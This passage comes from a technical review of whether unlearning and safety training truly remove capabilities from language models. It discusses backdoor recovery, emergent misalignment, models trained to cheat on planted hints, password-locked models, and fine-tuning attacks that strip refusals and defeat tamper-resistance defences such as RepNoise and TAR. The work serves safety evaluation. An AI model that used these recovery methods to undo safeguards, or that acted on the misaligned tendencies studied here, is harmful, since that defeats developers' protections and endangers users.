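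Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of cleaned and backdoored classifiers in varying proportions. With the ordinary cleaning methods, the trigger worked more than 20 per cent of the time once the backdoored weights made up somewhat over half the mixture. After cleaning with the real trigger, the trigger stayed ineffective until the backdoored share passed 80 per cent. They then designed a method that uses a reconstructed trigger to push the weights farther from the backdoored model, along the line that joins the cleaned and backdoored weights. In the experiment in the table, this method kept the trigger's success rate after retraining between 2.7 and 8.3 per cent for all four backdoors.

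Models that handle both pictures and text give a similar result. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), backdoors removed by pruning regained a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. Removing particular directions from the weights instead slowed the return considerably. The experiment didn't include a model that had never had the backdoor, so some of the recovery after 50 examples may have been new learning.

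### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it performs the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task well. A prompt that supplies the answer doesn't count as reasonable. By these definitions, a password-locked model possesses a skill that it doesn't exhibit.

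Refusal is a behaviour rather than a capability. Suppose a chat model declines to answer questions about a dangerous chemical, then answers them after a little fine-tuning. This shows that the refusal was shallow, but not that the model knew the chemistry, because a model that knows nothing about the subject can also stop refusing and write a confident, wrong answer. A tester has to score willingness and accuracy separately, and check accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning data. Greenblatt and colleagues raise a related doubt about earlier experiments in which fine-tuning undid safety training. They note that it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brought out abilities the model already had or taught them again.

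Yoon and colleagues separated the two in tests with fictional authors. They retrained unlearned models alongside models trained to say "I don't know" and models trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. These safety-trained models had stopped giving the authors' names sooner than the unlearned ones, but after retraining on name questions about other people, they recovered almost all the names within a few steps. The unlearned models recovered fewer. The retraining data didn't contain the names, so in this case the recovered answers show both that the models still had the knowledge and that their refusal was shallow.

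A tendency such as giving reckless advice may not depend on any special knowledge that a relearning test could find. Almost any language model can write bad advice because it has read plenty of it. The more relevant measure is how readily the model does so, which pretraining partly determines before any fine-tuning.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and attribute it to the difference in size between the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets. In their theory, further training on other data worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of 10,000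 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation.

In the main test, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models that saw more examples in the first stage started out better, but their performance fell faster in the second stage and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

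Another test used copies of a model saved at different points in fine-tuning. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers consistently gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's answers. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that returning to an earlier state is easier than moving to a later one. Some of the differences in loss were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. More importantly, the two copies trained on different texts, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier copy's answers were easier to predict.

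Neither test includes a model that never learned the behaviour, and it is hard to say what such a model would be. A pretrained model without safety training already gives unsafe answers, so we can't use it to measure how long a model would take to learn to give them.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* deals with this by comparing models that had different amounts of the same earlier training. The researchers trained models to give safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps. They then reversed the training until the share of safe answers was within half a percentage point of its original level, and repeated the original training. The longer a model had first trained on safe answers, the faster it returned to giving them. The same was true of positive and negative film reviews and of harmful advice, although the starting levels for harmful advice matched only to within three percentage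 points.

The paper's theory explains how two models with the same score can learn at different speeds. If S is the share of acceptable answers, a small amount of training changes it by an amount proportional to

S × (1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

Rebound works against whichever tendency the model currently has. The drive comes from the training data. In the simplest version of the theory, where each answer is a single token, it is

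drive = sum over answers of [P(answer, given acceptable) − P(answer, given unacceptable)] × share of the training data with that answer

Suppose two models each refuse half of all dangerous requests. One spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings, while the other, because of its earlier training, uses a single wording for half of them. If the new data contain only that wording, the drive is 0.1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Rebound reduces the difference, but the second model still learns faster.

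This example also points to a weakness in the evidence, which is that what survives may be a preference for certain phrases more than a tendency to be safe. In one run with the Gemma-2-2B model, the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.38 before any safety training, and −1.04 after the model had trained on them for 1,024 steps and then returned to the same safety score. The typical probability of each token thus rose from about 25 to about 35 per cent. But the model had trained on these same answers, so the rise could reflect either a memory of their wording or a disposition to refuse. Retraining on safe answers in a new style would be a better test.

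### Misbehaviour that returns more slowly

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it give harmful answers in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, produced it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and then suppressed it with several methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, and another added reinforcement learning. Their own method also had the model continue from partly written harmful answers and rewarded it for recovering. They then trained all the resulting models on insecure code again, and trained the original model on it too. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge scored as misaligned.

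| Examples of insecure code | 0 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| Suppressed by fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Suppressed with reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| Suppressed by training on recovery | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

The model that had never been taught the misbehaviour learned it fastest. After 2,000 examples, the model suppressed by fine-tuning had an excess gain of about −8.5 points, which on a simple reading would mean that none of the misaligned training had survived.

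That reading is too simple, because the suppressed models had also had safety training that the untaught model lacked. The safety training may have slowed the return of the behaviour even if some effects of the earlier misalignment training survived. He and colleagues were measuring how durable each method is, and their design suits that purpose. A relearning test would also need a model that had the same safety training without first being misaligned.

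*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives another reason to match the safety training. It trained models to follow a written set of principles, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers. Refusals eroded in all the models, but less in those trained on the principles than in the model they started from. The result was much the same when the principles left out the rule about avoiding harm. So the slower erosion doesn't seem to have depended on that rule, and even training with a different purpose can make a comparison unequal.

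He and colleagues also trained models to cheat on exam questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Before this training, GPT-OSS-20B already did this on 26 per cent of the questions it could otherwise answer. Fine-tuning the cheating model on honest answers lowered the rate to 5.9 per cent, and later training on unrelated reasoning problems raised it to 11.1 per cent. The increase could be the trained cheating coming back or a drift towards the original model's 26 per cent. Tendencies often have no natural starting level comparable to chance, which is where a model starts on a fact it never learned.

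### When the untaught model also learns in a few steps

Suppose a suppressed model needs 4 steps to recover a fact and an untaught model needs 40 to learn it. For a tendency that is cheap to teach, the figures might be 3 and 5. The saving is still 40 per cent, but the gap has shrunk from 36 steps to 2. If the number of steps varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. One pair of runs is enough to detect a gap of 36. For a gap of 2, the 95 per cent margin of error is

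1.96 × 2.8 / √(number of pairs)

and it takes eight pairs to bring this below 2.

Many tendencies do change this easily. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code realigned a misaligned model in 35 steps by the main score, though some other measures of misbehaviour took much longer to improve. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that 107 steps of training on corrected answers lowered the misalignment rate from about 28 to 2.4 per cent. The same number of steps on unrelated material lowered it to 14.9 per cent, so about half of the reduction required no corrections.

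Superficial features of the data can produce the same impression. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few well-behaved examples erased misalignment almost at once. It then evened out incidental differences between the datasets while keeping their meaning, and the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Repeated cycles got faster in Davidson and Mozer's image tasks, but this does not always happen. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) took a Llama model through five rounds of harmful and corrective training, and its behaviour swung less in each direction until it settled.

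The misalignment score is less certain than a count of correct birth cities. He and colleagues had several models judge the answers. Before any training on insecure code, one judge rated 1.4 per cent of the untaught model's answers as misaligned, while another rated 13 per cent. If a judge rates answers as misaligned because of their tone, a small change in style could look like a returning disposition.

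Testers can slow the learning down to make a small gap visible. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* used learning rates of one millionth or less, partly to follow the changes step by step, and Min and colleagues used very few triggered pictures. Choosing a tendency that is hard to acquire would help more. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. If misalignment returned within a few steps in a model that normally takes that long to develop it, that would be strong evidence that traces of the earlier training remained.

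## Can a capability be present and still be slow to return?

A model can keep a capability and still be slow to recover it, so a relearning test can miss it. Leftover optimiser state or damage from unlearning can slow recovery by accident. Some developers also slow it deliberately, by training models to resist fine-tuning before they release the weights.

### The same knowledge at two learning rates

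Suppose an early part of a network computes a signal s, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. A later weight g carries the signal to the output, g × s. The developer has set g to 0, and a tester now trains g alone until the right answer gives an output of 1. With the same loss as in the two-weight network, each step multiplies the remaining error by

1 − learning rate × s²

At a learning rate of 0.1, the output passes .9 after 22 steps. Suppose the developer has also shrunk the signal for the right answer from 1 to 0.1. The signal still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but at the same learning rate the output needs 2,302 steps to pass .9. At a learning rate of 10, it needs 22 steps again.

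The tester can't use a learning rate of 10 on the whole network. Each step would multiply the error in a weight that carries a signal of size 1 by −9, which would soon ruin whatever that weight does. Training g alone avoids the problem. So whether the tester finds the knowledge depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights are trained, even though the knowledge is the same in every case.

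### Four ways to resist fine-tuning

RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced, tries to scramble a model's internal features for harmful text. It minimises

loss on harmless text + α × noise term − β × loss on harmful text

RepNoise's noise term, applied layer by layer, is small when the activations for harmful text look like random noise. The stated aim is to remove information, but Rosati and colleagues count a defence as successful if an attack needs more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. A model could meet that standard with the information still inside it.

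Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates. Without a defence, the model's harmfulness score rose from .05 to between .47 and .74. With the RepNoise defence, it never exceeded .13. The protection depended on the early layers and disappeared when they froze the first ten during defence training. They also report that higher learning rates and more data can still defeat RepNoise.

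TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that has already gone through unlearning or refusal training. In each round they fine-tune a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measure a resistance loss on the result. They then adjust the weights from before the attack so that the next attack will end with a lower resistance loss. The full objective is to minimise

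λ₁ × average resistance loss after an attack + λ₂ × loss on retained material

For hazardous knowledge, the resistance loss is low when the attacked model's predictions are close to uniform. An earlier method instead maximized the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss was low in later steps. A tester who stopped early would have mistaken this delay for resistance.

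TAR aims to make it hard for an attacker with limited computing power, for instance enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning, to recover a capability. Across 26 attacks aimed at recovering a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, accuracy afterwards averaged 35.2 per cent with TAR, compared with 64.9 per cent with RMU and 70.5 per cent for the undefended model. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent before any attack. It was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights, and against some learning rates that were not used in its training. An average over attacks can hide such failures, even though a single successful attack is enough to recover the capability.

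Flat-loss training tries to keep the behaviour suppressed after small changes to the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues applied it to unlearning in 2025, using a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, place it in a family of defences that minimise

the highest value of [suppression loss at θ + δ] over all allowed δ + λ × loss on general tasks at θ

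Here θ is the model's weights, and δ is any change to them up to a chosen size. In unlearning, the suppression loss is low when the model does not produce the forgotten material. The objective therefore favours weights from which no small change brings the material back. It does not constrain what the weights still contain or what happens after a larger change.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that divides the forget set into groups and unlearns them in stages. With groups A, B and C, the developer unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Qian and colleagues suspect that retraining on some facts brings back others because ordinary unlearning creates a single block shared by all of them. The stages are meant to create several blocks,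 so that retraining on B should remove the blocks that cover B but leave the one that covers only A. The method aims to stop recovery from spreading, which doesn't require removing the information from the model.

In a small classification task, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93 per cent after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30 per cent after layered unlearning. Layering did not protect B, which returned to 96 per cent accuracy after retraining on A. The protection was similarly one-way with RMU on the language model Zephyr-7B.

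This is close to the case that Deeb and Roger feared, in which a model hides facts separately and a test on held-out items misses them. A tester who happened to retrain on B would conclude that A was gone. Qian and colleagues also recovered more by retraining on ordinary text about the subject than on multiple-choice questions, and the difference was largest when they retrained on later groups and tested earlier ones.

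### When the recipe changes

Deeb and Roger applied their held-out test to a RepNoise model that its developers supplied. For this model they tried more learning rates and training lengths than in their other experiments. With the best settings, its accuracy was as good as the original model's after fine-tuning.

RepNoise would have looked much more thorough under one of the narrower recipes. The check didn't include a model that had never been taught the answers, so it is stronger evidence against RepNoise's resistance than against the claim that it removes information. If the training and test questions had more in common than Deeb and Roger thought, the retraining could have taught both models some of the answers. According to Zloczower and colleagues, a separate study by Qi, Wei and colleagues found that conclusions about RepNoise and TAR could also reverse with a new random seed, a different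 learning-rate schedule or other fine-tuning data.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search as standard for models trained to refuse harmful requests. It tested 21 models against nine types of attack, with 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. It reports the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general exam. All 21 models, including five with special defences, exceeded .74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The TAR defence lowered the worst result by .12, but the defended model scored only about .18 on the exam before any attack, against .45 for the same model undefended.

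The limit on lost ability keeps the search from selecting settings that badly damage a model. Without this limit, the settings that produced the most harmful answers from Qwen3-8B also cut its exam score from 59 to 18 per cent. A model this damaged may agree to every request but give answers that are of little use.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned the settings of two defences against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. For a defence called Booster, tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from .56 to .07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was .82 or more with every version of both defences. Testing only the weak attack could therefore have made the tuned Booster look effective.

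Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack for longer. They applied six defences, one of them a version of flat-loss training, to four chat models. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful answers for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of .37 on a similar scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between .515 and .527, and the undefended one finished at .528.

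The exception was Zephyr with a defence called VAA, where harmfulness never passed .07. But that model's general ability was only .425 before the attack, compared with .664 without the defence. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness peaked at .363 and then fell to .241 while general ability dropped from .455 to .255, so a single measurement at the end would have missed the peak.

These runs test how long resistance lasts. They can't show that anything had survived in the weights, because nine thousand harmful answers might teach the behaviour to a model that never had it. Each run used a single seed. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 337 steps, so an attacker with a shorter schedule might need less training than the curves suggest.

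### How much does a slow result count?

In the invented figures from the beginning, a suppressed model with a residual pathway relearned faster than an untaught one nine times in ten, and a model without a pathway did so one time in ten. A slow result therefore has a probability of .1 if there is a pathway and .9 if there isn't, so it divides the odds of a pathway by nine. But if the developer has trained the model to resist this kind of fine-tuning, a model with a pathway might be slow eight times in ten. A slow result would then reduce the odds only to .8/.9, or 89 per cent, of what they were, and the tester would learn almost nothing from it.

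Trying more recipes helps because one success is enough to show that the capability was present. If a recipe recovers held-out facts that an untaught model can't produce, those facts were in the weights, however many other recipes failed. Averaging over all the recipes would obscure that evidence, so it's better to report the best result, along with a full list of the recipes tried.

But the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose a test has 157 held-out questions with four options each, as Deeb and Roger's did, and the model knows none of the answers. Its scores would average 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If 40 recipes gave independent scores, the best would average about 32 per cent. Luck may account for some of the 31.2 per cent that Deeb and Roger's untaught model reached on invented birthdays. To correct for this, the tester can choose the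 recipe using half of the held-out questions and report the score on the other half. The tester should run the same search for the untaught model. When measuring speed, the tester should compare the models using each one's fastest usable recipe.

Such a search has no natural end. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from research on attacks that alter a model's inputs: double the number of steps and check that the attack does no better. If it does, the original number of steps was too small. A similar check would suit the range of learning rates, since a best result at the edge of the range suggests that a wider range might produce a better one.

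### Unlearning in the minor components

Language models have a counterpart to the small signal in the invented network. For each token, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most across the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

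In a study from May 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component, and how much of that movement relearning reversed. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change there. It reversed much less along the minor ones. A simplified theory, which treats the changes as small, gives the share that relearning reverses as roughly

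1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90 per cent of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the average direction and the largest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which steers the unlearning towards the minor components. Combined with two other recent techniques, this step kept accuracy on held-out computer security questions to 31.6 per cent after relearning. When they subtracted the same number of random directions as a control, accuracy after relearning was 37.6 per cent.

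Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every pass of unlearning and ran the same relearning attack on every copy. To allow for unequal forgetting, they then compared copies that had nearly equal accuracy before the attack and similar losses on general text. Both methods in the table use the other two techniques. The last column subtracts the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

| Subject | Minor-component step | Unlearned | Relearned | Relearned, above guessing |
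|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | No | 23.6% | 38.9% | 13.9 points |
| Computer security | Yes | 23.9% | 32.6% | 7.6 points |
| Biology | No | 23.2% | 29.6% | 4.6 points |
| Biology | Yes | 22.8% | 25.4% | 0.4 points |

The advantage remains after the matching, so a lower starting score can't explain it. This shows that two models can have equally low scores before an attack but differ considerably in what the attack recovers. It doesn't show that the minor-component step removed more information. According to the formula, changes to the minor components also reverse with enough steps, so the method would slow recovery rather than prevent it.

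Xiao and colleagues also argue that the delay might be permanent for held-out facts. They say that gradients from different examples tend to cancel along minor components, so training on related facts may never rebuild the missing ones. In one attack they tested, the suppressed model was trained to imitate the original's activations on the facts the attacker has. Accuracy on held-out security questions reached only 28.7 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent after gradient ascent. Both results favour the method, but the study reports the best stage of each relearning run and describes no search over learning rates, and RepNoise failed under such a search.

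Flat-loss training had mixed results in the same study. Adding it to gradient ascent made no useful difference on the security questions, where the score after relearning was 57.7 per cent with it and 57.0 per cent without it. Adding it to the same two techniques lowered the score from 37.2 to 28.5 per cent, which is lower than the 31.6 per cent for the minor-component step. In biology, it raised the score from 29.7 to 31.4 per cent. These models were not matched for forgetting.

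### Cost and presence

If every retraining method an attacker has the resources to use is slow, the practical risk falls even when the information remains in the model. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing information, and that making it hard enough to access could be sufficient. Suppose a model that was never taught hazardous biology needs 10,000 training steps to learn it, and a defended model needs at least 9,500 to recover it. The defended model may still contain nearly everything it learned, but an attacker gains almost nothing by starting from it.

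The relevant quantity for this argument is

cost of recovery = the lowest cost of any recipe that restores the capability and leaves the model usable

A test can only put an upper limit on how much training a model needs to recover a capability, because a more efficient method may exist that nobody has tried. Past estimates have tended to be too high. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while in other groups' tests the best defences lasted several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models had hardly learned the hazardous material because it was filtered from the training data, retrained them for more steps and on more distinct examples than any earlier study that they knew of.

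The cost can also fall after release. One attacker may have to try 40 recipes to find one that works, but if they publish it, everyone else needs to run only that one. Five hundred steps of fine-tuning is a small expense for many organisations.

How much the presence of information matters depends on whether an attacker could get it elsewhere. Someone who wants a model to explain published biology can train it on the publications, so a defence that makes recovery take as much work as that training achieves most of what a defence can. But someone who doesn't know the woman's birth city can't teach it to a model that never learned it, and a model that still holds the suppressed fact remains a possible source for as long as copies exist.

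## Does the test agree with other ways of finding hidden knowledge?

A relearning test can miss a capability that returns slowly, and it requires training the model. Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge without changing the model, by reading its activations or output probabilities. The results of these methods agree fairly well with relearning tests on models deliberately built to hide facts, but often conflict with them on models that have gone through ordinary unlearning.

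### Reading a model without training it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a tester trains on a model's activations. To look for birth cities, the tester collects the activations at one layer for many people and fits a weighted sum of them for each city. The tester then tries the probe on people who were not in its training data, because a probe with hundreds of inputs or more could have memorised the names it was trained on. If the probe picks the right city for these new people more often than chance, that layer contains information about the city that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

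The logit lens needs no training. At its last layer, a language model normalises the activations and multiplies them by an output matrix to get a score for every token. The lens applies the same two steps to an earlier layer:

scores at a middle layer = output matrix × normalised activations at that layer

If "Lisbon" scores highly in the middle of the network and poorly at the end, later layers are probably suppressing it. The lens relies on the middle layers representing words in roughly the same way as the last one.

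The tester can also check the probability the model gives to the correct answer, even when the model names another city. An unusually high or low probability may be a trace of earlier training. As with relearning, the tester has to compare all these results with those from an untaught model.

### Models known to hold the facts

Kaleem tested these methods on versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million) whose internal state is known. The facts were the birth cities of 156 invented people: 48 to forget, 60 to retain and 48 whom no model learned about.

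The present model learned the first two groups. The untaught model had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten. For the suppressed models, Kaleem applied NPO to only the last layer of one version and to about the last quarter of the layers in another, so the facts remain in the frozen lower layers, as in Deeb and Roger's test.

To keep general damage from confusing the comparison, Kaleem stopped unlearning as soon as a model met three conditions. The model had to get at most 15 per cent of the forgotten cities right, keep at least 80 per cent of the present model's accuracy on the retained cities, and have a perplexity on ordinary text at most 1.2 times the present model's.

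For the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on facts about half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half. A control run used people no model had learned about. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers held-out facts, not how many steps it takes to reach a threshold.

Each test gives a score for every forgotten person. Kaleem compared the scores from two models using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen score from one model is higher than one from the other, with ties counting as half. Suppose a suppressed model scores .2, .5 and .9 for three people and an untaught model scores .1, .3 and .4. The suppressed model's score is higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or .78. An AUROC of .5 means the test doesn't distinguish the models. An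 AUROC near 0 means the test separates them as well as it would with an AUROC near 1, but with the order of the scores reversed.

| Test | AUROC, suppressed against untaught |
|---|---|
| Answers to the original questions | .52–.55 |
| Answers to reworded questions | .51–.58 |
| Linear probe at the last layer | .81–.89 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | .88–1.00 |
| Relearning gain | .65–.80 |

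Asking questions was nearly useless for detecting the hidden facts, but the other three tests all detected them. Untaught models trained with other seeds mostly scored between .44 and .56, so ordinary variation between training runs does not explain the high values for the probe and the lens. Detection with the lens was easy here because the activations in the frozen layers are exactly the same as in the present model. Relearning gain was the least sensitive of the three, even though the model certainly contained the facts.

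Checking a test on known cases can also show that it doesn't work. Kaleem had previously counted unlearning as specific to the forgotten facts if their activations moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for other people. On GPT-2, a mathematical procedure that provably removes all linear information about the cities failed this test, but on Qwen3, a suppressed model with 27 of its 28 layers unchanged passed it. How far activations move doesn't show whether they still carry the fact.

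### A probe finds nothing, but the facts return

Kaleem then applied the tests to models unlearned in the usual way, without freezing the lower layers to hide the facts. Gradient difference never met the three conditions on either model, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2. On Qwen3, Kaleem had to raise the perplexity limit to 1.35 for NPO to meet them.

| Unlearned model | Linear probes | Logit lens | Relearning gain |
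|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | .52–.61 | .51–.55 | .61–.69 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | .54–.62 | .32–.42 | .58–.61 |
| Qwen3, RMU (one run) | .50–.54 | .76 | .82 |

These are again AUROCs against the untaught model. Kaleem concludes that the probes find no more trace of the facts in these models than in the untaught model, but that these models relearn the facts much faster than it does. The conflict is clear for RMU, which scores .50 to .54 on the probes and .82 on relearning.

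The evidence for NPO is weaker, particularly on Qwen3. Its relearning values of .58 to .61 are no higher than the last-layer probe's .57 to .62, which Kaleem treats as a sign that the facts are gone. Two unrelated sets of 48 scores would give an AUROC between about .38 and .62 by chance in 19 cases out of 20. Kaleem also used only one untaught seed for relearning, so we don't know how much two untaught models would differ on this test.

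The gap looks larger on Kaleem's second scale, which puts the untaught model at 0 and the present model at 1. On Qwen3, the NPO models score .01 to .11 with a probe three quarters of the way up the network, but .70 to .84 with relearning. The RMU model scores 3.2 with relearning, which would put it far above the present model, which knows all the facts. But the present model is a poor upper reference point because it already answers almost every question correctly and so has little accuracy left to gain. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the present and untaught models barely differ.

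The way Kaleem applied RMU probably explains the conflict on that model. The training changed weights in only three of the 28 layers, and the first 18 layers still compute exactly what they did in the present model. The probe results come from layers above the change, where RMU had disrupted the activations. RMU couldn't have removed anything from the layers below the change, and the lens did find a partial trace in the middle of the network. The probe results were accurate for the layers tested, but they didn't show that the model had lost the facts.

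This explanation doesn't apply to NPO, which trained the whole network. Kaleem suggests that the network's weights may have stayed close to the earlier solution even though its activations no longer carry a linear signal. Kodama and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their networks for logical formulas.

### Why the readings differ

A linear probe can miss knowledge that another method can find in the same activations. In earlier tests on WMDP, linear probes had found little after RMU. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a new output matrix for each layer to write out complete answers, using 80 per cent of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. In a Zephyr model, this method recovered considerably more hazardous biology after RMU than after NPO, although the RMU model scored lower on the multiple-choice test.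 Because the matrices were trained on forgotten material, some of their success could come from patterns in the answers. Training a matrix on the activations of a model that was never taught the material would show how much.

The logit lens can go wrong if unlearning changes how the middle layers represent words. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid this by letting the original model interpret the activations. They run the original model on a question and its answer, replace its activations at one layer with those of the suppressed model, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the answer stays likely, the suppressed model's activations still contain what the original needs to produce it. They then do the same with the untaught model's activations and calculate:

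share erased at a layer = fall in log-probability with the suppressed model's activations / fall with the untaught model's activations

They limit this share to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers that encode the fact, giving more weight to layers where the untaught model's activations cause a larger fall. In one example, a Llama model had learned to say "I don't know" when asked what genre a fictional author wrote in. For the answer, "historical fiction", the lens gave an erasure score of .801 and activation patching gave .209. The lens readings indicated complete erasure in several middle layers, but the original model could still decode the answer from the same activations. This example shows that it is risky to treat low lens readings as confirmation that knowledge is gone, as *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

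Across 60 models, half of them trained on the forget set, patching distinguished the two halves with an AUROC of .971, compared with .927 for the lens. Lee, Kim and Jo also fine-tuned 150 unlearned models and an untaught one on the forget set for one epoch. In the unlearned models that seemed to have forgotten and still worked properly, the overlap between answers and the correct text rose far more than in the untaught model, but the patching score changed about as much as it did in the untaught model. This fits the idea that relearning mostly restores access to knowledge that patching had already found.

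Larger models show a similar pattern to Kaleem's. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used a probe to find which of several possible answers a model recognises as correct. The probe identified the right answer 93 per cent of the time in a password-locked model with nine billion parameters, and 90 per cent of the time in one suppressed by circuit breaking. In a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the rate for hazardous biology fell from 85 per cent to 36 per cent after RMU and 38 per cent after NPO. The rate was 35 per cent on questions that the model had never been able to answer.

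Dingeto takes such a fall as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but accepts that fine-tuning can bring some of it back. Ataee and Triantafillou's results with RMU on Llama cast doubt on that inference, because retraining restored nearly all the lost accuracy on hazardous subjects. However, the two studies used different models, so they don't directly compare the tests.

Probes can also find a trace where relearning might not. In the invented network with the shrunken signal, a probe could give the signal ten times the weight. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish passages that a model had memorised from similar passages that it hadn't. In a small model that had memorised one sentence, the probe still made no errors after five different unlearning methods. It detected whether a text was memorised, not what the text contained, which may be one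 reason the result differs from Kaleem's. Part of the signal also had nothing to do with memory, since in a separate check on a language model, random weights gave more than half the effect that the trained weights did.

A probe's accuracy can also mislead if it falls below chance. If a probe chooses between two classes and is always wrong, reversing its answers makes it always right. Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. They found that some models' knowledge looked erased when judged by raw accuracy, although a probe could still separate the two classes.

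If a probe finds no trace of the knowledge but relearning brings back held-out facts, the relearning result should count for more, because the probe may have read the wrong layer or looked for the wrong pattern. This holds only if a model that was never taught the facts doesn't produce them after the same training. If the probe succeeds but relearning is slow, the tester should check the probe on an untaught model and then try other training recipes. Both results may also be right, since activations can carry a fact that the rest of the network no longer uses, and weights can make a fact easy to relearn even though the activations don't currently express it.

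### Answers that are too unlikely

The answer probabilities gave Kaleem the most consistent result. The untaught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about one chance in 8,000. The suppressed models averaged −46 and −28, and the NPO models averaged −33 (about one chance in 200 trillion) and −36. On Qwen3, the answer's log-probability was 23 to 46 nats lower than the untaught model's after NPO, and about 8 nats lower after RMU. The AUROC was between .10 and .17 for every unlearned model.

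NPO and RMU both lowered the log-probability of the answers about forgotten people. Some of the fall was general damage, because NPO also lowered the answers about people whom no model knew by 10 to 17 nats. The answers about forgotten people fell by a further 8 to 32 nats after NPO, and by about 7 after RMU. There is no reason for a model never trained on facts about a person to give their true city such a low probability.

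The likely cause is that the training objective doesn't stop at the right place. *FaLW* (2026) argues this for image classifiers. An unlearning method that uses only the forgotten examples keeps pushing the probability of the true class towards zero, although a model never trained on those examples would still classify some of them correctly from general knowledge.

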